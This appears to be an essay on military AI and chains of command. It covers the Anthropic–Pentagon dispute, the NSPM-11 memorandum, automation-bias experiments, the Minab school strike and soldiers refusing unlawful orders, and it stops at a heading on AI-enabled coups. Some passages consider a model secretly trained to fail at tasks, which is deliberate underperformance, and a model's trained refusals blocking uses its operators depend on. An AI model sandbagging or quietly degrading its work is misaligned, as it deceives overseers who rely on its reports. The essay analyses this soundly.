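On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. They had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that they would grant the request. For now the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and keep it out of defence work. Judge Lin ruled against the broader measures, which were Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on contractors doing unrelated business with the company.

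### Whether a supplier may refuse

Trump wrote that the decision about how the military fights "belongs to YOUR COMMANDER-IN-CHIEF", and Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Their argument about legitimacy is serious. Voters chose the president, and Congress can limit the president's orders by law, but Amodei is unelected and his company's terms of service are not law. If every supplier added its own conditions, the limits on the captain's drones would come partly from people voters could not remove.

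Michael said, for example, that Anthropic's leaders had told him in a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company "in real time" for an exception to one of its two limits. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other part in operational decisions. But if Michael's account is right, a commander would have needed a company executive's approval to use a weapon, and that is the hardest part of Anthropic's position to defend.

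Amodei agreed that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI can do. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On this view, Anthropic was declining to sell its product for those two uses rather than giving anyone orders.

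In Feaver's theory, an agent shirks by accepting a task and then quietly doing something else. A company that refuses before it signs has not shirked, because the government knows its position and can find another supplier. Secretly training a model to fail at a task would be a very dangerous form of shirking. The two courts differed largely over whether the Pentagon had grounds to fear this.

Anthropic's openness counts in its favour, since a saboteur would have had more reason to sign the contract and say nothing. The Pentagon can reply that a company prepared to lose a large contract on principle might act on the same principle when it trains its next model, and that tests might not reveal it. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. However,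 the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other such model. This opacity is therefore a reason to test every supplier's models more thoroughly, and distrust of one company needs some other justification.

Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years, and the company estimated that the full set of measures against it would cost at least ten times as much, "multiple billions" in 2026 revenue alone. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute supported the Pentagon in court, but he accepts that a company may "criticize the government and decline its business" (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*). In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argues that the ruling exposes other American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges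 DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

A penalty that large should make suppliers obedient, but it may also make them keep quiet about faults. The Pentagon needs to know if a model confuses ambulances with gun carriages, and the engineers who trained it may be the first to find out. A company that expects to be ruined for saying its product cannot do a task safely has a reason to deliver it anyway.

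Both sides appealed to the law, but Congress has legislated very little on the subject. No federal statute specifically bans lethal autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite Directive 3000.09 itself. In practice, "all lawful uses" therefore means every use that the executive considers lawful, unless a court or Congress disagrees. Anthropic's two limits partly filled this gap, but a contract is a poor substitute for a law because it binds only one supplier and the parties can renegotiate it in private.

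### Presidential memorandum NSPM-11

Trump tried to settle the supplier's place in the chain of command on 5 June 2026, while both cases were pending. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) defines the chain as "the properly designated succession of individuals" who exercise authority, direction and control to accomplish a lawful objective. An AI model cannot belong to it because a model is not an individual, and a supplier's executive could belong only if someone with authority designated them. The memorandum keeps commanders and agency heads accountable for the use of AI, but it does not specify who decides whether an objective is lawful.

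Under the memorandum's main rule for suppliers, agencies must ensure, by contract or other means, that no company is able to prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on, to disable or degrade it, or to "materially modify" it without the government's knowledge and approval. The rule covers capability, so a company that kept a remote off switch would break it even if the company promised never to use the switch. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, describes all of these actions as forbidden "without prior approval". The memorandum itself can be read more strictly, as a ban on off switches even if the government agrees to them.

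Anthropic had no such switch for Claude Gov, so the rule would have changed little there. Refusals learned in training are a harder case, because a model that will not select human targets prevents a use of the system even though nobody at the company has intervened. The memorandum calls for AI to be "steerable", meaning that its users or makers can shape its internal behaviour towards given objectives. This suggests that the government expects to have unwanted refusals removed, but the text does not specify whether a trained refusal breaks the rule.

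It also does not name the official who must approve a modification. If the company found a way to make the drone better at recognising ambulances, somebody would have to authorise the change, and a slow approval would leave the worse version in service. An official who signed quickly without looking at the test results would satisfy the rule but exercise little control.

As far as the law permits, agencies must also end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" contrary to the memorandum's policies. This requirement also covers subcontractors. Agency heads can grant waivers of up to a year for reasons such as urgent operations or testing, and must report each waiver to two White House advisers within 30 days. The memorandum does not require them to tell Congress, whereas the Pentagon must notify the defence committees when it waives its review of an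 autonomous weapon.

The government's other protection is to avoid depending on one company. The memorandum orders agencies to bring in models from several suppliers quickly, and the Pentagon had announced agreements with eight AI companies in May. This seems the soundest part of the policy, because a military with several good suppliers can let one refuse without losing much, so it has less need to punish refusal.

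Vinh Nguyen, the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, thinks the memorandum leaves open the central question of who should draw the line between permitted and forbidden uses. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, by Nguyen and the former Pentagon official Michael Horowitz, Nguyen argues that Congress should draw it, rather than the company, the executive or the courts. Horowitz approves of the emphasis on human accountability but doubts that people will trust this White House to carry it out. The memorandum creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, so a ban on unlawful surveillance depends initially on the executive restraining itself.

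### Competence against control

The Pentagon faces a problem common to governments that buy military AI. Johansen and Kruck (2025) argue in *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation* that a government wants suppliers that are both highly capable and easy to control, but cannot maximize both. Capable companies are hard to control because they have knowledge that officials lack and have other customers. Strict control slows them down or drives them away. A government can build its own expertise instead, but then it loses much of what the companies know.

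Johansen and Kruck expect a government's choice to depend on two pressures. Rapid technological change makes private expertise more valuable, and strong rivalry with another power makes control more important. They derive four forms of control from the combinations of these pressures and match them to periods in the American development of autonomous weapons.

| Technological change | Rivalry | Expected form of control | Period in the United States |
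|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Moderate | The state and companies build expertise together | 1990s |
| Strong | Moderate | Light rules, with companies largely regulating themselves | 2000s to mid-2010s |
| Moderate | Strong | The state builds its own expertise | Mid to late 2010s |
| Strong | Strong | Binding rules, monitoring and penalties | Early 2020s |

Each arrangement disappointed the officials who had chosen it. Under the light rules, the army relied heavily on Boeing to manage Future Combat Systems, a plan for linked crewed and uncrewed vehicles, had trouble supervising it, and eventually cancelled the programme. Later the Pentagon tried to build its own expertise but could not compete with private firms for talented staff. By 2023 industry was producing more than 70 per cent of the large "foundation" models on which other AI products depend.

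The weakest part of the history is the claim that technological change slowed in the late 2010s. Johansen and Kruck base it largely on patents, which levelled off for several years. But patent counts can miss breakthroughs such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. If change was rapid, the theory implies that binding rules should have come several years earlier than they did.

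The theory fits 2026 better because change is very fast, the rivalry with China is intense, and the government has turned to compulsory clauses and penalties. As the theory predicts, the government has lost some competence by tightening control, since the Pentagon is removing a model that Hegseth himself said had "exquisite capabilities". But control over the supplier is different from control over the weapon, because the "all lawful uses" clause strengthens the government's hold on the company while removing two limits on what the government may do with the AI.

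American suppliers had refused before. In 2018, after protests by its employees, Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) treats the Anthropic dispute as a return of that tension. The government imposed no comparable penalty on Google, which left when its contract ended.

### Suppliers in China

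Johansen and Kruck studied only the United States but expect other advanced democracies to face the trade-off. China seems to face it too, because it has very capable private AI companies and leaders who want firm control.

The Communist Party operates directly inside those companies. Its charter calls for a party organisation in any firm with at least three party members, and company law requires the firm to accommodate the organisation's activities. The influence of these organisations varies. In some private firms they do little more than hold study sessions, while in state-owned firms the party committee discusses major decisions before the board does.

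*Military-civil fusion* is the policy of sharing technology, people and facilities between the civilian economy and the armed forces. Xi made it a national strategy in 2015 and has chaired the party commission in charge of it since 2017. Much of it works through financial incentives, with the army publishing requests that companies compete to fulfil. The state can also compel cooperation, because the 2017 intelligence law obliges organisations to assist state intelligence work and defence law lets the state requisition civilian property.

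Chinese companies can publicly state limits on how their products are used. Unitree, a robot maker, signed a pledge in 2022 with Boston Dynamics and others not to weaponise its general-purpose robots. Two years later, Chinese soldiers exercised in Cambodia with a rifle mounted on a robot dog that closely resembled a Unitree model. The company said it did not sell to the military. If the robot was a Unitree, the army could have bought it from someone else, and the pledge gave the company no way to prevent that.

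No Chinese AI company is known to have openly refused the army as Anthropic refused the Pentagon. A private refusal would probably stay private, so the lack of known refusals does not prove that every company is willing. Chinese executives know the risks of public criticism. In November 2020, regulators halted the share sale of Ant Group, a financial technology company, days after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them in a speech. An executive who refused the army could not count on a judge to suspend its measures against the company within three weeks, as a US judge did for Anthropic.

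Some companies' AI reaches the Chinese army without their agreement. In 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some from the army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted Llama, a model by the American company Meta, for military intelligence work. Meta's terms forbade military use, but anyone who has downloaded a model can run and retrain it without the maker's help, so Meta could only protest.

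### Suppliers in Russia

Russia's large arms makers mostly belong to the state or depend on its orders. Rostec, the biggest group, is a state corporation, and the president appoints its head. A July 2022 law forbids companies to refuse defence contracts that support military operations abroad, and legislators made repeated refusal a crime two months later. A Russian company in Anthropic's position would therefore have broken the law simply by declining the contract.

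The volunteer workshops that supply small drones have more freedom than the state's biggest firms, because a workshop with no state contract can stop work or turn down a request. This does little to protect civilians, since people who volunteer to arm a unit rarely want to restrict how it fights. The workshops will also lose some of this freedom as Belousov brings their products under the ministry.

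Skilled workers can still refuse military work by leaving the country. In December 2022 Russia's digital minister said that about 100,000 IT specialists, roughly a tenth of the workforce at Russian technology companies, had left that year and not returned. Many left to avoid mobilisation or sanctions and had no particular objection to military AI. The state could compel the companies to sign contracts, but it lost some of the people who would have done the work.

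Chinese and Russian commanders therefore have less reason to worry that a domestic supplier will withdraw a system or argue about its use. That is an advantage in a war, and it keeps private executives out of the chain of command. But the same arrangement makes it hard for anyone outside the state to tell its leaders, or the public, that a model is unfit for the job. An engineer in Moscow who thinks a drone's software should not choose targets in a city can tell a manager, but the manager cannot lawfully turn down the contract.

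## Testing whether the person in the loop exercises judgment

An officer who approves targets recommended by a machine can have as little influence as the engineer in Moscow, whose objections to a drone's software change nothing. All three governments say that a human makes the final decision, and for most attacks this is probably true. But that human may approve an attack without exercising any judgment, and researchers can partly test for this by experiment.

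Suppose the captain's brigade uses software that nominates targets, and a major at headquarters must approve each one. The major's screen shows a building, the label "ammunition store" and a button. The approval is a real decision only if the major has four things:

- **Time** to check at least one fact about the building.
- **Independent information**, such as a fresh photograph or a call to somebody who has seen the place, that does not come from the same source as the label.
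- **Training** in how the software fails, and enough practice to recognise an ammunition store without it.
- **Freedom to say no** without having to prove the software wrong and without suffering for it.

Having more of one condition does not make up for lacking another. A major with an hour but no second source can only reread the label. In *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026), Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College quotes a similar list from the political theorist Elke Schwarz, which also requires the system to be predictable and properly tested.

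Officers can easily think they have independent information when they don't. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, recalls leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts suggested the enemy was closing in, snipers reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. The snipers and gunners were on the same mountain and probably expected the same enemy, so the three reports may have been worth little more than one. Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions might have helped, but opposes letting it make the decision.

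### Experiments on taking a machine's advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. In 2003, crews of American Patriot missile batteries, whose units habitually relied on the automatic settings, shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. The opposite error, *algorithm aversion*, is rejecting good advice because a machine produced it. In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board, although the ship's combat system had correct data on the plane.

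The largest experiment on the subject is now mainly of historical interest. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in 2022, 1,000 in each of nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice said to come from either an AI or a human analyst. The adviser had either been tested extensively or was still in training, and the advice was right or wrong at random. Participants could then change their answer.

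Participants changed their answer 23 per cent of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the people who knew least about AI had a 20 per cent chance of switching, compared with 25 per cent for people with a little knowledge and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this pattern as beginner's overconfidence. Participants who had identified every practice aircraft correctly switched after AI advice about 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who had identified none correctly.

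These figures measure switching, which is not always a mistake, since the AI's advice can lead a person to replace a wrong answer with a right one. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin addressed this problem in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), for which they gave the same test to cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. They counted only the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer by eye, and only when the AI contradicted the participant's first answer.

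| | West Point cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| People in the sample | 236 | 702 |
| Rounds counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice, share of rounds counted | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected right advice, share of rounds counted | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row is the most useful for judging a reviewer, because it leaves out the rounds in which the AI was right. It also adjusts for differences such as age, sex and practice scores. Even the cadets gave up a correct answer about one time in twelve. They did pay attention to evidence about the adviser. Whether it was a human or an AI, they switched nearly twice as often when it had been extensively tested.

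Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may explain the difference, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets were volunteers, 45 per cent of those invited, and took the test three years after the public did. They were also much better at the task beforehand, identifying 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, compared with 52 per cent for the public, which is barely better than guessing. The statistical analysis adjusts for practice scores but not for every other difference between cadets and people answering an online survey.

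The test was also easier than the major's job in two ways. First, participants gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, so they had something to defend, while the major sees the label first and has to find a reason to disagree with it. Second, the AI was often wrong, which kept people alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier studies which found that people make more of these errors when a system is consistently accurate. A major whose software has been right 500 times in a row has an understandable reason to stop checking, so better software can make the remaining errors harder to catch.

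Both groups rejected good advice much more often than they followed bad advice. Training that taught officers only to distrust software could make this worse. They might, for example, ignore a warning that a building is a school.

### What senior officers say they trust

In October 2023, Lushenko surveyed senior officers studying at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, a group closer to the people who would run such a system. Most were between 36 and 55. Each officer read nine scenarios about a new AI technology in a large war. Nine features of the technology varied at random, so Lushenko could estimate how much each one affected the officers' trust, measured on a scale from 0 to 1.

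Full autonomy lowered trust by 0.09 compared with control shared between human and machine. The highest level of precision raised trust by 0.11 compared with the lowest, and international regulation raised it by 0.09 compared with none. Civilian casualties had by far the largest effect, with the worst toll in the survey lowering trust by 0.31 compared with the smallest. Whether China or Russia had adopted the same technology made no clear difference.

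This is encouraging about the officers' values. But the scenarios told them how many civilians would die, while the major has to find that out. The survey also recorded officers' stated opinions, which may not match what they approve. In an earlier article, *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, Lushenko (2023) warned that officers can approve AI they do not trust. An inspector who wants to know whether reviewers check their targets therefore has to watch them work.

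### A thousand targets in a day

In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, American forces used AI to select targets on a large scale for the first time, according to The Decoder. They used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines images with other intelligence to help staff identify targets. Anthropic's Claude ran inside it, and the two reportedly suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

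Kahn and colleagues report that before the war, the army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match, with 20 people, the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That saves a great deal of labour, but many of the people no longer needed would have looked at the same target and might have noticed if something was wrong.

A thousand targets a day means one every 86 seconds on average. The Pentagon has not published the number of reviewers, but assuming 25 worked in parallel, each target could have about 36 minutes. Keeping 25 on duty around the clock would take 75 people in eight-hour shifts. If every target needed two reviewers, the time would fall to 18 minutes. If half the day's targets arrived within four hours, reviewers would have about 12 minutes for each of those, even with one reviewer per target.

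The real review times could be very different. Armed forces compile lists of fixed targets over many years, and officers may have reviewed most of the first day's list weeks before the war, but a mobile missile launcher might leave them only a few minutes. Reviewing a target early gives officers more time, but the review can be out of date when the attack begins.

A reviewer can look up a building on a public satellite map in two or three minutes, so thirty-six minutes may be enough if the procedure requires that check. The reviewer also needs to know how far to trust the software under that day's conditions. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data published in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. These figures are too old to describe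 the version used in Iran. But the drop in bad weather is the same kind of failure as that of the drone trained on summer pictures. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) calls this brittleness. The major could not learn of it from a single average accuracy figure.

Supporters of such systems expect them to reduce civilian deaths, since better information should mean fewer mistakes. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) looked at early uses of Maven in Somalia and found no evidence of such a reduction. Civilian harm increased after Maven was introduced, but the first Trump administration had loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia at about the same time, in 2017, so it is difficult to tell how much the software contributed.

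### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN mission counted 157 deaths, while Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. The school stood next to an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval compound, and its building had once belonged to that compound.

A US military inquiry reached a preliminary finding within two weeks. The New York Times (2026) reported that the inquiry held the United States responsible, and that officers at Central Command, which ran the campaign, had produced the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. Better information was publicly available. Satellite images show that the school had its own entrances by early 2016, and a play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017, according to an analysis in The Philadelphia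 Inquirer (2026).

The rest of the account depends on what unnamed officials and other sources have told reporters:

- An analyst noticed the changes at the site and flagged them in 2019, but nobody involved in the strike saw the note, because the relevant computer systems did not exchange data. The Decoder takes this from the *Los Angeles Times*.
- The Pentagon's platform for developing targets contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and commanders bypassed them for "expediency". Three sources told CNN so, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.
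- Maven recommended the school site as a target, Bloomberg reported in September. Officials involved in the Pentagon's review also blamed staffing cuts and overreliance on AI, as Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarises the same investigation.

The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, published in March, disagree with the last of these, but both versions could be true. People failed to correct a database and, if Bloomberg is right, the software then turned the old entry into a recommendation that other people accepted.

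President Trump publicly suggested that Iran might be responsible, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth alleged that Iran was using schools to launch attacks. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said AI tools helped pick targets but humans approved the strike, according to Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that David Petraeus, a retired general who once held Cooper's post, also believes a human made the final decision. They are probably right. If so, the Pentagon kept its promise of human control, but that did not prevent the children's deaths.

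Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, September 2026). TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) reports that by November the company was emphasising the protection of civilians in its sales pitch. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*, June 2026). He plausibly did not know, since Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude. Anthropic, one of the organisations best able to find a fault in the model, therefore lacked the records it would need to do so.

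The Pentagon opened a formal investigation into the Iran school strike in March, and Central Command received the findings in April. An official told CNN that the military then needed more time because the failures went back years, according to a report carried by KEYT. In July members of Congress demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Pentagon had not released them by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026).

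Until it does, outsiders can only partly assess the review of this target, because they do not know how long anyone spent on it or what training that person had. The 2019 note and a public map contained independent information, but it apparently never reached the reviewer. The word "expediency" suggests that the pressure to keep up the pace left little room for refusal. The law of war requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify a target, and checking a public map was certainly feasible. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using such old intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions.

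If these reports are right, a single strike involved both of the errors that the experiments measure. Officers accepted a wrong recommendation from one piece of software and disregarded a correct warning from another. Both errors avoided the delay of rejecting the target or re-verifying it. This suggests that the officers' attitude to machines mattered less than their need for speed. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told a congressional hearing in September that human approval may not be enough.

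### The same screen in another army

None of the experiments described here tested Chinese or Russian officers. Horowitz and Kahn's sample included about 1,000 city residents from each country, but they were civilians, and the published analysis gives no separate results for them. Otherwise the public evidence is mostly opinion, such as the *PLA Daily* article about models that flatter commanders, or Luzin's expectation that Russian officers would either follow a system mechanically or ignore it. Either military may have run its own experiments and kept them secret.

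What follows is therefore inference. American results might not apply to other armies even if officers everywhere interpret a screen the same way, because the consequences of refusing differ between armies.

Suppose the major thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the building is civilian. If the major rejects the strike, there is a 60 per cent chance of having passed up a real target. Superiors notice half of such omissions and impose a penalty of 2, so the expected penalty for rejecting the strike is 0.6 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.6. If the major approves it, one wrongful strike in ten comes to light and brings a penalty of 10, so the expected penalty is 0.4 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.4, which makes approval the safer choice for the major. With these invented figures, a major who cared only about the penalties would reject the strike only if the building was more likely than not to be civilian.

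An officer punished for missing quotas has more reason to approve strikes. If superiors notice every strike that fails to take place, the expected penalty for refusing doubles, and the major now approves any building whose chance of being civilian is below two thirds. Russian commanders' treatment of officers who report failure makes such pressure plausible in Russia, but any army can create it. American commanders in Vietnam judged units by their body counts, which encouraged soldiers to count dead civilians as enemies.

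An officer in an army that rewards initiative may find it easier to refuse a strike, because such an army expects juniors to depart from a plan that no longer makes sense. But superiors usually recognise initiative by its results, and a destroyed target is easier to notice than a building that was rightly spared. The American emphasis on initiative could therefore encourage officers to strike faster, unless commanders make a point of praising good refusals.

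An officer who shares decisions with a commissar gains a second reviewer. If each would independently catch half of the wrong targets, together they would catch three quarters, but if both rely on the same label, the second may catch almost nothing that the first missed. The commissar could make refusal safer by sharing responsibility for it, or harder by treating hesitation as a sign of weak commitment. As a simple precaution, each could write down an opinion before seeing the other's or the software's, as the participants in the aircraft experiment did.

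An army can test all this in peacetime by planting errors. Airport security managers similarly insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage to see whether screeners notice. In an exercise, examiners could add known schools and clinics to the list of nominated targets, then record how many the reviewers rejected and whether they consulted a second source. The list would also need real targets, or a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

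The test needs to be large. A team that catches all 20 planted errors could still miss as many as 14 per cent of such errors over time, at 95 per cent confidence. It would have to catch about 300 in a row to show that it misses fewer than 1 per cent. The reviewers must not know which targets are false. A commander afraid of a bad result would be tempted to tell them, so the examiners should come from outside the chain of command and keep the list of false targets secret.

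## What happens when an order is unlawful or the leadership is disputed

It is much harder for an officer to refuse a superior's order than to reject a target suggested by software, and armies punish those who refuse orders. Yet any ruler who wants to use force depends on people who could refuse, whether or not the law gives them that right. For example, an order to clear a crowd from a square needs drivers, gunners, radio operators and a general to send them. In both China and the United States, the order fails if enough of them stay in barracks.

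The risk that soldiers will refuse an unlawful order often restrains leaders before anybody disobeys, because they hesitate to give an order they expect to be refused. This check weakens as fewer people are needed to carry out the order. Suppose an order to fire on a crowd requires thirty people, any of whom could stop it, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of refusing. There is a 79 per cent chance that somebody stops the order. If software replaces 27 of them, the chance falls to 14 per cent.

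The figures are invented and too simple. Soldiers watch what their comrades do, so refusals tend to come in clusters or not at all. Leaders can also replace people who refuse, if they have time.

### General Xu in Beijing

On 18 May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian received orders to bring 15,000 soldiers of his 38th Group Army and at least 200 armoured vehicles into Beijing by 20 May, to enforce martial law against the protests in Tiananmen Square. A recording of his closed trial leaked in November 2025. Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025), a translated transcript of the recording, gives his account of refusing the order.

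Xu told his superiors that the protests were a political matter. He said that the lines are clear in a battle, but that here "good people and bad people are mixed together". He suggested that the Politburo, the government and the CMC discuss the order properly, and said the legislature could too. Then he telephoned the order to his army's political commissar and declined to lead the operation himself. He told the court that he had thought the unit should obey but was unwilling to take part himself.

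According to Torigian's *Obedience, Ambiguity, and Punishment* (2026), Xu's colleagues changed his mind the next day, and he began preparing the move. He did not know that Yang Shangkun, the CMC's secretary-general, had decided the night before to remove him. The 38th set off without him. On 20 May Beijing residents blocked its way to the centre, but two weeks later its soldiers were among those who shot their way in. According to O'Neill's *The story of an army commander who disobeyed Deng*, Xu went to prison for five years and then had to live outside Beijing.

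One general's refusal did not stop the operation, because his superiors decided within a night to replace him. Torigian notes that the news still reached the students almost at once and distracted other commanders. The crowds of 20 May delayed the army far more than his refusal did, because the leadership could not replace 15,000 soldiers who were not yet ready to shoot.

A Chinese Communist Party document of 1980 contained an exception that might have covered Xu. It obliged members to carry out decisions they disagreed with, unless doing so would "immediately cause serious consequences". Xu cited it in his defence. To charge Xu, the prosecution had to borrow from another offence. The indictment, which appears in Human Rights in China's *Trial Transcript of General Xu Qinxian* (2025), applies a military regulation "by reference". Xu objected that this was an analogy with disobedience in wartime,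 and that martial law was not war. Both arguments failed because the party controlled the court.

In an internal speech that Torigian quotes, Xi Jinping said the Party survived 1989 because the military "remained loyal to the Party's command". A leader who thinks this way has a reason to want weapons that cannot hesitate, though no public evidence shows that Xi has bought any for that purpose.

### Moscow in 1991 and the road from Rostov in 2023

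The Soviet plotters of August 1991 faced many more refusals at once. They sent tanks and paratroopers into Moscow on 19 August. Major Sergei Evdokimov, a battalion commander, moved his tanks to protect the Russian parliament, where Boris Yeltsin was leading the resistance. The commanders of the air force and the airborne troops worked to prevent an assault. Officers of Alpha, the KGB's commando unit, refused to storm the building. On 21 August Yazov, the defence minister, withdrew the troops. The plotters could have replaced any one of these officers, as the Chinese leadership had replaced Xu, but they could not replace all of them within two days.

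In June 2023 similar reluctance among Russian troops helped a mutiny by Wagner, a private army that had fought for Russia in Ukraine. Wagner seized the military headquarters in Rostov-on-Don and sent a column towards Moscow. In a televised address, President Putin called the mutiny treason. Russian aircraft attacked the column, and Wagner shot down several of them, killing about a dozen airmen. Most ground units along the route neither fought Wagner nor joined it. The column was about 200 kilometres from Moscow when Wagner's leader, Yevgeny Prigozhin, accepted a deal that the president of Belarus had arranged. Prigozhin died in a plane crash two months later.

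Prigozhin demanded the removal of the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff but did not claim the presidency, so soldiers could stand aside without choosing a new ruler. Some probably sympathised with him. Others may have had no orders, or no weapons that could stop armoured vehicles.

Autonomous weapons under Moscow's control might have destroyed the column within an hour and killed some of the motorists on the same road. In August 1991, Yazov would have controlled the same weapons and would not have needed Alpha's consent. Soldiers' ability to refuse orders restrains whoever is trying to use force, lawfully or not.

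### The American duty to disobey

American soldiers must obey lawful orders and may presume that an order is lawful. But obedience is no defence if the soldier knew the order was unlawful, or if a person "of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known it. A court martial convicted Lieutenant William Calley in 1971 of murdering villagers at My Lai in Vietnam, although he said he was following orders. Under the Pentagon's law of war manual, an order to fire on shipwrecked people, for example, is clearly illegal.

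The duty to refuse covers only clearly unlawful orders. If the case is doubtful, a soldier who refuses risks punishment should a military judge later find the order lawful. On paper, Russia's criminal code similarly excuses soldiers who refuse an order they know to be unlawful, but in September 2022 Russia's legislators raised the penalties for refusing to fight.

In November 2025 six Democratic members of Congress, all with backgrounds in the military or intelligence, told service members in a video that they "must refuse illegal orders". According to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon attempt to reduce Mark Kelly’s retired military rank*, the six were thinking of National Guard deployments in American cities and strikes on boats said to carry drugs. President Trump called the video seditious behaviour, "punishable by DEATH". In February 2026 a grand jury declined to indict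 the six.

Hegseth, the defence secretary, could discipline only one of them, Arizona senator Mark Kelly, whose bill supplied part of the Senate's text on autonomous weapons. Good Morning America explains that Kelly is the only one who served long enough to retire from the military, and military law still applies to retired officers who draw a pension. In January Hegseth censured him and ordered a 45-day review that could have cut his rank and pension. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Mark Kelly v. Pete Hegseth* (2026), the letter of censure cited the video and Kelly's criticism of a boat strike aimed at two survivors of an earlier one.

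Kelly sued, and on 12 February Judge Richard Leon blocked the punishment. The government had relied on *Parker v. Levy* (1974), in which the Supreme Court upheld the imprisonment of a serving officer who had urged soldiers to refuse to go to Vietnam. The Court cited the "fundamental necessity for obedience" in the armed forces (Reason, 2026). Leon wrote that no court had applied that reasoning to retired officers, let alone to one who oversees the military in Congress. Hegseth responded, "Sedition is sedition, 'Captain'" (Michigan Public, 2026), and the government gave notice of appeal that month (OPB, *Pentagon appeals order blocking Sen. Mark Kelly’s punishment for call to resist*, 2026).

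The appeals court heard the case on 7 May, and two of the three judges seemed to favour Kelly. Judge Florence Pan suggested that the court might uphold Leon's decision without settling how freely retired officers may speak, according to Bloomberg Government's *Court Leans to Mark Kelly Over Pentagon in Free-Speech Fight*. No ruling was public by early December, so Leon's order remains in force.

Hegseth's side has a reasonable point about discipline, because the video did not identify any unlawful order for a sailor to refuse. Forty-one former military leaders replied in a brief that Kelly had only restated "a settled principle of military law", according to States United's *Kelly v. Hegseth*. They are right about the law, and soldiers are unlikely to act on a duty to refuse unlawful orders if they have not heard of it. But the case is about a senator's speech, so it will not decide whether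 any order to strike a boat was unlawful or what would have happened to a sailor who refused one.

### How AI could make a coup easier

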